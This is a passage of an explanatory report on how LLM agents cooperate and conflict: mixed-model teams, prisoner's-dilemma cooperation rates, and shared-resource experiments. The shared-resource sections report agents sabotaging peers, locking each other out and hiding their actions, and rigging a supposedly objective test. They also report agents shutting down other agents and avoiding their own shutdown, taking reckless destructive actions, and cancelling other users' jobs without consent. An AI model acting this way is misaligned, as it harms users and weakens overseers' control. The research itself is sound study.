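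A weak partner can cause such losses even when the agents' habits don't conflict. Both agents have to approve every move, so one that misreads its map can spoil the whole route and pull the score below the average of the two uniform pairs. This explanation is weaker when a mixed pair scores below both uniform pairs. The clearest case is Grok 3 and GPT-4.1 mini, which scored 0.29 together, while Grok 3 scored 0.41 with a copy of itself and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.39 with a copy of itself. Nearly all of that loss occurred when GPT-4.1 mini spoke first.

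Some of the gains from mixing reflect problems with the uniform pairs more than benefits of mixing. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes got stuck confirming their last move instead of proposing the next one. At other times they split up to explore separately, which the scoring program could not handle. A different partner may have broken the first habit, but the scoring failure made the uniform pair's score too low and the gain from mixing too large.

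Davidson and colleagues estimate that the odds of any disagreement were 0.60 times as high in uniform pairs, made up of two copies of the same model, as in comparable mixed pairs. If a mixed pair disagreed in half of its conversations, a similar uniform pair would disagree in about 37%. Once a disagreement arose, however, uniform pairs were as likely as mixed ones to be arguing about strategy or the meaning of coordinates rather than about facts.

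Disagreement between models can be useful. In one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected a correct move because it had misread its own map. Grok 3 Mini pointed out that the map Gemini had shared earlier showed a clear path, and Gemini corrected itself. A more agreeable partner might have accepted the mistake.

### Teams of three in a survival game

Mixing had a more consistent effect in ALEM, the survival game that Tessera and colleagues use to study teams of three agents. The game rewards base tasks, such as gathering materials and making tools, separately from coordination tasks. Some coordination tasks require two or three agents to act on the same target in the same step. In others, one agent starts a job and another must finish it within a short time. Each agent is also a warrior, forager or miner, which makes it better at certain actions.

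The table shows scores for the hardest setting as percentages of the possible reward. The uniform-team and mixed-score columns refer to coordination only. Models appear in the order warrior, forager, miner.

| Mixed team | Weakest uniform team | Uniform average | Mixed score | Coordination difference | Base-task difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B, Gemma 4 26B, Gemma 4 31B | 3.2 | 7.2 | 5.9 | −1.3 | +1.1 |
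| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Gemma 4 31B | 4.2 | 10.2 | 7.3 | −2.9 | +2.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Qwen3.6 27B | 4.2 | 9.6 | 7.4 | −2.2 | +0.5 |
| GPT-5.4, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6 27B | 4.2 | 6.7 | 3.7 | −3.0 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemma 4 26B, Gemma 4 31B | 8.8 | 11.9 | 5.0 | −6.9 | −0.1 |
| Gemma 4 26B, Gemma 4 31B, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.8 | 11.9 | 8.6 | −3.3 | +1.0 |

All six mixed teams scored below their uniform average on coordination, by 3.3 percentage points on average. Their reward for base tasks rose by 1.1 points on average.

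The scoring rules could produce part of this contrast even if the models had no trouble understanding each other. A team earns the reward for an achievement as soon as one member unlocks it, so on base tasks a strong agent can make up for weaker ones. Many coordination tasks need several agents to act correctly, so a weak agent can keep the whole team from succeeding.

Under a stricter comparison, three of the six mixed teams did worse than the weakest of the uniform teams, but two of them by no more than half a point. The third team, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as warrior and two Gemma models, scored 5.0, although uniform teams of each Gemma model scored at least 8.8. Weak members alone are unlikely to explain that result.

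How the roles were assigned may explain some of it. When Tessera and colleagues rotated the roles so that Gemini became the miner, the same three models' score rose by 3.6 points to 8.6. That was still below their uniform average of 11.9, but the gain was larger than the average loss from mixing. Testing only the first arrangement would have made these models seem far less compatible than they turned out to be.

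Tessera and colleagues suggest that the models may use messages differently or plan over different lengths of time. They did not test this in mixed teams, but they did remove communication from two uniform teams. Gemini's coordination score fell from 17.5% to 5.3% and Gemma 4 31B's from 8.8% to 3.8%, while their base-task scores changed much less. Coordination in this game depends on messages, so a mismatch in how models use them could seriously harm coordination. The two models do use messages differently, as 35.7% of Gemini's dealt with the timing of actions, compared with 21.7% of Gemma's.

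Messages helped much more in ALEM than in CooperBench, perhaps because the tasks require different kinds of agreement. Agents in ALEM mostly need to agree on where to meet and when to act. The coding agents in CooperBench also agreed on where each would edit, which is why they had fewer merge conflicts, but they still had to write code that worked together.

The evidence from ALEM is limited to one game and six teams, two of which contain the same models. Most teams played only ten games, and none included a Claude model. The results make it plausible that mixing models reduces performance on tasks that need close coordination, but they do not show how large the reduction would be in other work.

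### Pooling answers

Mixing models has a clearer advantage when agents answer the same question and combine their answers. The agents do not need to coordinate their actions, and a second model helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. If three copies of one model share a misconception, voting cannot correct it, whereas one of three different models may get the answer right.

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) estimates the effective size of teams that debate a question before answering, which is roughly the number of independent agents that the team is worth. As a team of copies grows, its effective size approaches a ceiling, because additional copies mostly repeat what the others have said. The estimated ceiling was higher for mixed teams than for uniform ones, but still below three agents: 1.86 versus 1.18 on hard general-knowledge questions, 2.85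 versus 1.74 on hard arithmetic problems, and 1.80 versus 1.24 on graduate-level science questions. Models from the same family also agreed with each other more than models from different families, so two models from one maker bring less variety than two from different makers.

Variety is useful only if the models are also good enough. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) presents a method that tests each candidate model alone, then picks a team by balancing the members' quality with how rarely they make the same errors. On several sets of test questions, these teams did better than teams of the same size chosen for quality alone. The result supports careful selection, but it does not show that a random mixture would beat copies of the best model.

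Mixed teams can also lose their advantage through discussion. The teams that Pappu and colleagues tested did worse than their best member even when the agents knew which of them was the expert. They tended to compromise between the expert's answer and the others, and larger teams did so more. This compromising also made the teams harder to mislead when one member deliberately argued for a wrong answer, so training agents to defer to experts could make them easier to deceive.

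## How mismatched habits of cooperation turn into mutual defection

Most of the agents described so far shared a goal, so they could not gain by defecting against a partner. Agents that act for different principals often can, as in the prisoner's dilemma. If the same two agents meet many times, cooperating can still be in each agent's interest, because the other can punish a defection in later rounds. Whether cooperation lasts depends on how each agent responds to the other, and language models differ widely in how they respond.

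### The repeated game

In the version given earlier, each player earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 3 and leaves the other with 0. Suppose that after every round there is a probability $\delta$ of another one. Suppose also that both players follow grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the partner defects and then defects for the rest of the game. A player who always cooperates can expect to earn $2/(1-\delta)$ in total. A player who defects at once earns 3 now and 1 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good if

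$$\frac{2}{1-\delta} \geq 3 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

which simplifies to $\delta \geq 1/2$. The threat of punishment can therefore sustain cooperation if another round is at least as likely as not.

The threat of punishment fails to deter defection if both players know which round is last. Nobody can punish a defection in that round, so both should defect. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In experiments, people and many language models cooperate anyway.

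Two probabilities roughly describe a player: $r$, the chance of cooperating after the partner cooperated, and $f$, the chance of cooperating after the partner defected, which measures forgiveness. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, has $r = 1$ and $f = 0$. Generous tit-for-tat also forgives some defections. If it forgives one in ten, $f = 0.1$. A player who always defects has $r = 0$ and $f = 0$.

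### Cooperation rates of 25 models

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, measured both numbers for 25 models from seven developers. The models played 38 games, including ten that tested cooperation (four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and six other dilemmas, such as splitting a restaurant bill equally). Most games lasted ten rounds. The prompts gave the number of rounds and labelled the options with arbitrary letters.

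Average cooperation in the ten games ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate in about 37% of prisoner's dilemmas that they play only once. The models were much more alike in coordination games, where coordination ranged from 62% to 85%.

Affonso sorted the models into types by how they responded to a partner's last move. The table gives one example of each.

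| Type | Example | Cooperation after partner cooperated | Cooperation after partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict reciprocator | Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Grudge-holder | Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Moderate reciprocator | GPT-4o Mini | 67.2% | 18.3% |
| Weak reciprocator | GPT-5.3 | 34.0% | 1.8% |
| Unconditional defector | GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Anti-reciprocator | Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

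The labels are less informative than the numbers. Affonso lists GPT-4.1 as a strict reciprocator, although it forgave only 1.5% of defections, which meets the definition of a grudge-holder. The labels also leave out timing. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of tenth rounds. An agent like Opus 4.6 would therefore often lose the last round to an agent like Gemini 3 Pro, even if the two had cooperated until then.

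A new version of a model can differ from its predecessor as much as from another maker's model. Among OpenAI's small models, the cooperation rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% for Gemini 2.5 and 56.8% for Gemini 3. Neither trend extended to every newer model. GPT-5.4's rate was 48.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 35.7%, down from 56.2% for Gemini 3 Pro. All these models have newer successors, whose rates could be quite different. A company that has tested how its agent works with a supplier's agent would need to repeat the test whenever either side changes models.

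Some of the comparisons are uneven. Nine frontier models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, played only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, with one trial for each combination of game and opponent. The other 16, mostly cheaper models, also played each other and their own copies, with five trials per combination. In the rounds that Affonso used to measure responses, Opus 4.6's partner had just cooperated 72% of the time, compared with 50% for the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku cooperated 39.8% of the time overall, but some of the gap between the two models' cooperation rates probably comes from their opponents.

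Only the 16 cheaper models provide evidence about mixed pairs. On average, most of them cooperated with other models no more often than with a copy of themselves. Mismatched habits could explain this, but so could a few bad partners. GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are among the 16, nearly always defect, so a model that answers defection with defection will cooperate less with the group than with its own copy.

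### A worked example

The two rates can show roughly how much cooperation a pair would lose through mixing. Suppose that each agent responds only to its partner's last move. If $x$ and $y$ are the long-run probabilities that the first and second agents cooperate, then

$$x = r_1 y + f_1(1-y)$$

$$y = r_2 x + f_2(1-x)$$

For Claude Opus 4.6, $r_1 = 0.928$ and $f_1 = 0.045$. For Gemini 3 Flash, $r_2 = 0.836$ and $f_2 = 0.003$. The equations become $x = 0.045 + 0.883y$ and $y = 0.003 + 0.833x$, which give $x \approx 0.18$ and $y \approx 0.15$.

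For two copies of one model, $x$ equals $y$ and the solution is

$$x = \frac{f}{f + (1-r)}$$

Long-run cooperation between copies thus depends on how often they forgive a defection compared with how often they defect on a partner that has just cooperated. The table also gives the probabilities for round ten of a game in which both agents cooperate in round one.

| Pair | Long-run cooperation | Cooperation in round 10 |
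|---|---|---|
| Two copies of Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| Two copies of Gemini 3 Flash | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| One of each | 0.18 and 0.15 | 0.40 and 0.35 |

In the long run, the mixed pair cooperates slightly less than the uniform average of 0.20, so the mixed-group difference is about −0.03. The Claude agent does much worse than with a copy of itself, but mainly because its new partner defects more and forgives less. With the payoffs above, moving from a uniform to a mixed pair lowers the Claude agent's average from 1.38 to 1.13 points per round and raises the Gemini agent's from 1.02 to 1.21, so their principals would disagree about whether to mix them.

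This calculation is an illustration, not a finding of Affonso's study, in which Opus 4.6 never played against Gemini 3 Flash. The rates pool ten different games, and the models could see the whole history of play, so a defection may have affected more than the next move. The rates also include defections in the last round, when there is no later round to affect. An agent that defected only in the tenth round against a partner that always cooperated would have a measured $r$ of 8/9, or 0.89. The long-run figures may therefore be too low for games without a known end.

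Replacing Gemini 3 Flash with GPT-5 Nano gives a much larger loss of cooperation. The Claude agent would cooperate 5% of the time and the GPT agent 1%, compared with an average of 20% in uniform groups. This loss doesn't require a misunderstanding, since GPT-5 Nano defects whatever its partner does. A single defector can therefore cause a large negative mixed-group difference in a prisoner's dilemma.

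### One small model that defects

The same pattern appeared in real games between four open models from 2024: Llama-3-8B and the larger Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) paired the models in every combination. Each pair played a 50-round prisoner's dilemma ten times in each order, and each model answered with a single word.

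Any two of the three larger models cooperated in every round of every run. Whenever Llama-3-8B took part, the pair fell into mutual defection, and neither player cooperated in more than about three of the 50 rounds on average. The larger models stopped cooperating soon after they met a partner that defected.

One model, Llama-3-8B, explains most of what Lekeas and Stamatopoulos call contagion. It cooperated in only about 2% of rounds even against its own copy. The mixed pairs' cooperation rate was more than 45 percentage points below the average for pairs of identical models, but no lower than the rate for two copies of Llama-3-8B. The larger models tended to retaliate, which made the defection mutual. Retaliating was sensible, since a model that kept cooperating would have earned nothing while its partner took the highest payoff.

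In the stag hunt, however, where no player gains by betraying a cooperative partner, Llama-3-8B almost always settled on the same choice as the larger models.

Llama-3-8B's defection also depended on how the prompt presented the game. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos removed the name "Prisoner's Dilemma" and rescaled the payoffs without changing the incentives, two copies of the model cooperated in every round. The larger models were also sensitive to wording. Changing the labels "Cooperate" and "Defect" to "Circle" and "Square" lowered their cooperation rates with copies of themselves from 100% to between 36% and 52%. They also defected much more when asked to reason step by step before choosing. In mixed pairs, this reasoning made the collapse of cooperation with Llama-3-8B less severe, but it also made the larger models cooperate less with each other.

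Two agents could therefore clash because their makers described the same situation differently, even if both used the same model. The language of the prompt can matter too. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large play games in English and Vietnamese. The language sometimes affected their strategies as much as the choice of model did.

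### Tournaments

Tournaments test a wider range of partners. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments in which language models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, mostly against classic strategies. After each phase, the agents with the best scores could gain copies, while the others could lose them. The number of rounds was random, and the agents knew the probability that a game would end after each round.

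The largest mismatch appeared when each round had a 75% chance of being the last. With $\delta$ at only 1/4, another round was too unlikely for punishment to sustain cooperation. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 2.2% of its moves, while GPT-4o mini cooperated in 95.7%. By the third phase, no copies of GPT-4o mini remained. The final population of 24 consisted of 16 Gemini agents and eight agents playing a version of tit-for-tat that starts by defecting.

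The same two models cooperated much more when games were likely to continue. In a tournament with a 10% chance of ending after each round, they played against a random player, an algorithm that tried to identify its opponent's strategy, and Claude 3 Haiku. All three language models cooperated in more than 92% of their moves, although they differed greatly in forgiveness. After cooperating with a partner that defected, Claude cooperated again 63% of the time, GPT-4o mini 47% and Gemini 9%. These differences, which matter only after a defection, did little harm because each model almost always continued to cooperate after mutual cooperation.

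Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and all the models are now outdated. Their cooperation rates also differ from Affonso's. GPT-4o mini cooperated in at least 87% of its moves in every tournament it entered, but in only 50.3% of its moves in Affonso's study. The difference may come from the games, the opponents, the known last round or the neutral labels, so a cooperation rate measured in one setting does not reliably predict the rate in another.

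Some models also fail to adjust when they are unlikely to meet the same partner again. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared small open models with people. People cooperated in 56.1% of decisions when they kept the same partner and in 28.5% when their partners changed. The Qwen model cooperated every time in both settings, and the Phi model cooperated more with changing partners (50.0%) than with the same partner (28.0%). Agents with such habits could easily lose out to agents that take advantage of strangers.

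In a different design, models write complete strategies in advance, and a program plays them against each other. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Gemini models (2.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro) for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, using three styles of prompt. Populations of 12 then evolved, with more successful strategies tending to replace the others, until only one attitude remained. When the three attitudes began in equal numbers, cooperation was the most common outcome for ten of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, and neutrality was the most common for the other two. This advantage weakened when 10% of moves were flipped at random, and aggressive outcomes became more common for all 12 combinations. But each population contained strategies from only one model, so the experiment does not show what happens when models from different makers interact.

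Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, combined strategies written by Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each model was told to write some strategies to benefit the group and others to benefit itself. Simulated users tended to copy the pairing of model and instruction that had earned other users more. In larger groups, selfish strategies came to dominate and total payoffs were low.

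Group size may explain why these results are bleaker than those for pairs. In one of the games Willis and colleagues used, a player can give up 1 point to produce 2 points that the group shares equally. The contributor gets back half a point in a group of four but only 0.03 points in a group of 64. Players also see only how many others contributed, so they cannot punish a particular free-rider. An agent that stops contributing in response to one selfish member hurts everyone, including those still cooperating.

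### Forgiveness and messages

Forgiveness can stop one defection from setting off a long series. If one tit-for-tat player defects by mistake, the other defects in response in the next round, and the two then take turns defecting. If 1% of moves go wrong at random, two such players cooperate half the time in the long run. If they instead forgive one defection in ten, they cooperate about 92% of the time at the same error rate.

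One forgiving player can help a mixed pair too. If the Gemini agent in the worked example forgave 10% of defections instead of 0.3%, both agents would cooperate about 38% of the time, as often as two copies of Claude Opus 4.6 do. The Gemini agent would earn 1.38 points per round instead of 1.21. Against a partner that always defects, however, it would earn only 0.9 points instead of almost 1. Forgiveness is therefore a good habit if most defections are mistakes or short-lived reprisals, but it loses points if many partners never cooperate.

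Language models can become more forgiving when conditions favor forgiveness. In one tournament, Payne and Alloui-Cros kept adding a player that moved at random. GPT-4o mini's forgiveness rate rose from 15.5% to 23.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 3.4% to 11.0%. The number of players using generous tit-for-tat doubled, while the number using ordinary tit-for-tat did not grow. Singh (2025) found in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* that models responded within a few rounds when an opponent changed its strategy. So an agent that resumes cooperating may not have to wait long for its partner to respond.

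If agents can exchange messages, one could explain that a defection was a mistake, or announce that it will cooperate from the next round on. Its partner could then forgive that defection without forgiving all others. Before the game starts, the agents could also agree on how to respond to defections, so that neither mistakes a reprisal for a new attack.

But talk alone does not change the payoffs. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, a player who has promised to cooperate still earns one point more by defecting. In a repeated game, the partner can punish a broken promise, which makes promises more credible. Affonso cites a 2018 experiment by Crandall and colleagues in which machine agents sustained cooperation with people when they could signal explicitly. The language models in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments and in Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's pairings could not send messages, so those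 results may understate how well different models can cooperate. The coding agents in CooperBench could talk freely, but they often broke promises or made ones their partners could not check.

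## Agents with conflicting instructions over a shared resource

Unlike a player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent working on a company's server may not know that another agent is present or be able to see what that agent just did. If their tasks are incompatible, the first sign may be that finished work disappears.

### From a blocked task to a countermeasure

Suppose one user tells an agent to rewrite a web service in the programming language Rust, and another user tells a second agent to rewrite the same service in Go. The Rust agent installs its version, and the Go agent then replaces it with its own. As far as the Go agent can tell, it has done its job and harmed nobody. But the Rust agent finds its program gone and reinstalls it, which replaces the Go version.

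The Rust agent can explain the loss by a technical fault, by another agent following different instructions or by sabotage. Say that it starts out giving these explanations probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. A fault would remove a newly installed program 10% of the time, and either kind of rival would do so 90% of the time. After three losses in a row, the probability of sabotage is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.9^3}{0.9 \times 0.1^3 + 0.09 \times 0.9^3 + 0.01 \times 0.9^3} \approx 0.10$$

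and conflicting instructions are the likeliest explanation, at 89%. But if the agent never thinks of conflicting instructions, the middle term of the denominator drops out and the probability of sabotage becomes 89%. These numbers are invented, but they show how an agent can reason correctly from what it sees and still mistake ordinary work for an attack.

An agent that believes it is being sabotaged has a reason to protect its work, for instance by blocking others from changing the server. If the Rust agent does this, the Go agent has much better evidence of hostility than the Rust agent had, because ordinary work rarely involves shutting out a colleague. If the Go agent then retaliates, the Rust agent's mistaken belief will seem confirmed. The agents escalate, each answering the other with a stronger or more harmful action, even though neither user wanted a conflict.

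### Three languages for one program

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes an experiment designed to create this situation. The researchers told three copies of the same Claude model to migrate one Python program, each to a different language. At first, no copy knew about the others. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

All the models soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage the others' work and protect their own by interfering with each other's programs, locking each other out and hiding what they were doing. Their methods became more aggressive over time.

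The researchers sorted the episodes by how they ended. In some, one agent won by force, taking away the others' access. In others, all but one agent gave up, or all the agents agreed to a truce. The rest were never settled. Mythos 5, then Anthropic's most capable model, reached a truce in 98% of its episodes (about 118 of 120). Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled.

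The 98% figure describes only how the episodes ended. In some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, one agent locked out the others, then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating and can use force sooner. On a real server, even a brief lockout could interrupt a service that customers depend on.

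A truce can also fail the users. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest over which language made the program run best. The Rust agent proposed an objective test that it expected Rust to win, and reasoned about how to keep its choice of measure from looking self-serving. The Go and TypeScript agents lost and handed over the program. At most one of the three users could have got what they asked for, but the agents decided which one without consulting any of them. In other episodes, the agents explained the conflict and asked a person to step in, which gave that person a chance to change the instructions.

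Because the three agents were copies of one model, differences in training cannot explain the fighting. Different goals were enough to cause it when the agents had access rights that let them lock each other out. Anthropic does not report a control in which all three copies had the same target language. The closest comparison is another experiment in the same report, in which up to 80 agents built a computer game together. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 coordinated badly there too, and often abandoned changes that conflicted with other agents' changes, but Anthropic describes no sabotage. The two tasks differ in too many ways to show whether copies with the same target language would also have fought.

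Agents can also come into conflict without opposed instructions. A commenter on Hacker News quoted an account of Mythos 5 agents that were solving mathematics problems and sometimes shared files and usage limits because of a setup error. Many shut down the agents they shared with and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. Some wrongly believed that a safety filter was stopping them. The account describes only one incident, but it suggests that competition for a resource can be enough to cause conflict if agents misjudge why their work keeps failing.

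Neither case shows what would happen if the agents also came from different makers. Since a truce required every agent's consent, one Mythos 5 agent could not have made peace if the other two kept fighting. Its 98% may therefore be of little use in predicting how it would do with other models. But an agent with different habits might break a deadlock between two copies of the same model.

### Would people clash too?

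The conflicting instructions were partly to blame. Two programmers given the same incompatible orders might also quarrel, and many people would blame their manager. Better behaviour by the agents could not have satisfied all three users, and the simplest remedy would have been to notice the conflict before assigning the work. But the instructions alone did not determine the outcome, since they led almost always to a truce with one model and mostly to force or stalemate with two others.

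People also have ways of containing such disputes. A programmer whose work keeps vanishing would probably ask around before locking anyone out, and would have to face the same colleagues the next day. Anthropic argues that agents lack equivalents of the reputations and courts that restrain people's behaviour. But the experiment included no human teams, so it does not measure how much better people would have done.

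In many of the episodes that ended in a truce, the agents had worked out that the others were following conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They apologised in writing, removed their harmful programs and agreed on how to stop. Anthropic suspects that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 kept escalating because they failed to consider the other agents' goals. This fits the example above, in which the outcome depends on an explanation that the agent overlooks. A stronger test would be to tell some agents about the others' instructions from the start and compare them with agents that have to find out for themselves.

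Understanding the other side may not be enough to prevent conflict. One Mythos Preview agent considered locking the others out and noted that this could harm "real colleagues", but weighed that harm against an endless fight that would make the service unusable. In a separate assessment, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal workings indicate it is aware that the actions are transgressive. Such an agent may need firmer limits on what it will do for its user, as well as better information about the other agents.

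### One agent per user or one for everyone

In the migration experiment, only one user could succeed. More often, requests compete for something that users can divide, such as a budget, and a sensible compromise exists. Paliskara and colleagues studied such cases in October 2026, using 77 scenarios in four settings. One setting was the queue of bug fixes described earlier, and the other three make up a benchmark called MAMUBench, which has 74 scenarios.

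Each scenario tests which gets the better overall result: a team with one agent per user, or a coordinator, a single agent that serves all the users. This comparison helps test the objection about human quarrels, because the coordinator receives the same competing requests. If those requests were the whole problem, the coordinator should do as badly as the team.

In the first MAMUBench setting, four to 16 researchers share an overnight computing budget that cannot cover all their jobs. For example, one user needs results for a launch review on Monday, while another says Friday is fine. The score is the value of the completed jobs as a percentage of the best possible value. Opus 5 scored 64% as a coordinator, 30% in teams that could exchange messages and 7% in teams that could not. Sonnet 5 scored 32%, 12% and 2% in the same conditions.

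Much of the trouble was that agents did nothing. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of GPT-5.6 Sol agents did something, but in teams of 16 only 10% and 25% did. Paliskara and colleagues think no agent took responsibility for deciding which jobs mattered most.

Models from different makers also treated other users' jobs differently. The GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank a peer's job without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. These counts rely on a Claude model's judgements of whether the peer had consented, which the researchers did not check against human judgements. Episodes with such interference usually scored higher than other episodes of the same scenario, perhaps because it freed budget for more valuable work. If an agent that interferes met one that never does, the second agent's user could easily lose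 out, but the experiment did not test this because each team used only one model.

The second setting is the fully booked clinic mentioned earlier, where each caller has an agent. To get an urgent patient seen in time, an agent has to move someone else's routine appointment and find that person a new one. In half the scenarios, the facts that make a case urgent are spread across several calls. In one, a man who takes the blood thinner warfarin calls about a routine test. His daughter, calling about her own inhaler, mentions that a dentist has just given him an antibiotic. Together, these facts mean he needs a blood test that day.

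The table shows the percentage of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one. The teams could exchange messages.

| Model | Coordinator, facts in one call | Team, facts in one call | Coordinator, facts in several calls | Team, facts in several calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.3 | 71.1 | 84.6 | 70.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7 | 85.2 | 59.6 | 44.8 |
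| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.8 | 92.8 | 92.6 | 56.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.9 | 89.6 | 70.2 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 92.1 | 82.5 | 76.3 | 67.9 |

Dividing the users among agents hurt the GPT models most when it also divided the facts. It hurt Opus 5 about as much either way, so missing information is not the main explanation for that model. Even when the facts arrived in several calls, at least one agent had all of them by the end of the episode for 80% of the patients whom Opus 5 teams failed. Opus 5 agents often booked an urgent patient for a later day, although the clinic's rules let them move a routine appointment instead. They were too reluctant to disturb someone else's plans, the opposite of the behaviour in the migration experiment.

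The size of the gaps should be interpreted with some caution. Paliskara and colleagues screened the clinic scenarios during development to make sure that a Sonnet 5 coordinator could succeed 80% of the time, which may bias the comparison in favour of coordinators.

The third setting involves group meals and trips. In one scenario, four colleagues share a dinner budget of $92. One of them, who has coeliac disease, asks for two cheap gluten-free side dishes so that the others can eat properly. Opus 5 honoured requests like this 88% of the time as a coordinator and 44% of the time in teams. Sonnet 5 did so 75% and 37% of the time, respectively.

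Timing explains part of this gap. For each of the four models tested, someone had sent the request to the agent that made the final commitment in at least 94% of completed team orders and bookings. But the agent had the request in view when it committed in only 47% to 67% of cases, depending on the model. When it did not, the team honoured the request much less often.

Agents also overrode each other. In 65% to 77% of team episodes, at least one agent made a change against the user's request, such as adding a dish the user had declined. One Sonnet 5 episode contained 519 such changes. Paliskara and colleagues could not establish that these changes caused the lower success rates, because agents sometimes restored the request before ordering.

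### Which remedies worked where

For the computing budget, the researchers added a team lead, an extra agent that directed the others and had no jobs of its own. Every version of the lead improved results at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. A lead that ranked jobs strictly by value did better than the coordinator in teams of four and eight, but not in teams of 16.

A lead helped much less in the other settings. The table compares remedies there, with the unaided team's success rate or score before the arrow. The rows for group orders cover reruns of failed episodes, and even the unaided teams succeeded in some of the reruns.

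| Setting | Remedy | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes, hardest scenario | Lead without further guidance | 65 → 38 | 55 → 44 |
| Bug fixes, hardest scenario | All agents know the order of priority | 65 → 97 | 55 → 67 |
| Bug fixes, hardest scenario | Same, and the last fix drops out | 65 → 83 | 55 → 95 |
| Clinic | Instructions to book urgent patients first and act on what other callers report | 70.5 → 95.3 | 65.3 → 91.8 |
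| Group orders and trips | Only a lead can place the order | 45.5 → 47.4 | 30.3 → 29.4 |
| Group orders and trips | No order until the agent has read its messages | 45.5 → 73.1 | 30.3 → 62.3 |

The remedies worked when they addressed the particular cause of failure. Giving one agent control of the checkout did not help if that agent still ordered before reading its messages. The best remedy could also depend on the model, as it did in the bug-fix scenario, although the two remedies that gave agents an order of priority had only four or five runs per model there.

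Written rules were less effective than a check built into the ordering system. When the researchers gave the agents house rules that included asking before changing another person's order, Opus 5 teams honoured 58% of requests instead of 44%, and Sonnet 5 teams 61% instead of 37%. But more than 90% of the unwanted changes to another person's order came before any message from that person's agent.

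Some of the improved teams beat the coordinator, but the comparison favours them. The clinic teams received instructions that the coordinator did not. For the computing budget, the lead had orders to put the money where it would do the most good, while the coordinator had orders to do its best for everyone. A coordinator with equally clear instructions might also have improved.

Using one agent for everyone also creates problems. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that most systems treat one dominant user's instructions as the only authority, whereas a coordinator has to weigh several users' demands. It also has to see everyone's information. Colleagues ordering dinner may accept that, but a buyer and a seller are unlikely to reveal their limits to the same agent, and companies in an open market may have nobody they all trust to appoint one.

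## Misread signals and escalation in simulated crises

Rival states have no authority above them that both trust, so each has to judge the other by what it says and does. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis described how this can bring two states close to war even if both only want to be safe. In his spiral model, one state moves troops to its border because it fears an attack. The other can't see that fear, and because the troops could also invade, it arms itself too. The first state knows its own move was defensive and assumes this is obvious, so it takes the response as proof of hostile intentions and sends more troops.

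States also use threats to deter each other, and a threat works only if both sides understand it the same way. Suppose a state would lose 4 points by backing down, while by holding firm it would lose 10 if its rival carries out a threat and nothing otherwise. The state should back down if it thinks the rival is more than 40% likely to act. Suppose the rival uses words that it reserves for when it is 80% likely to act. A state that has mostly heard such words from bluffers may put the probability at 20% and hold firm, and the rival must then either act or lose its credibility. The reverse error is even more dangerous because a state that mistakes a routine warning for the start of an attack may strike first. Copies of the same model might agree on what a threat means more often than models from different makers do.

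### A tournament of nuclear crises

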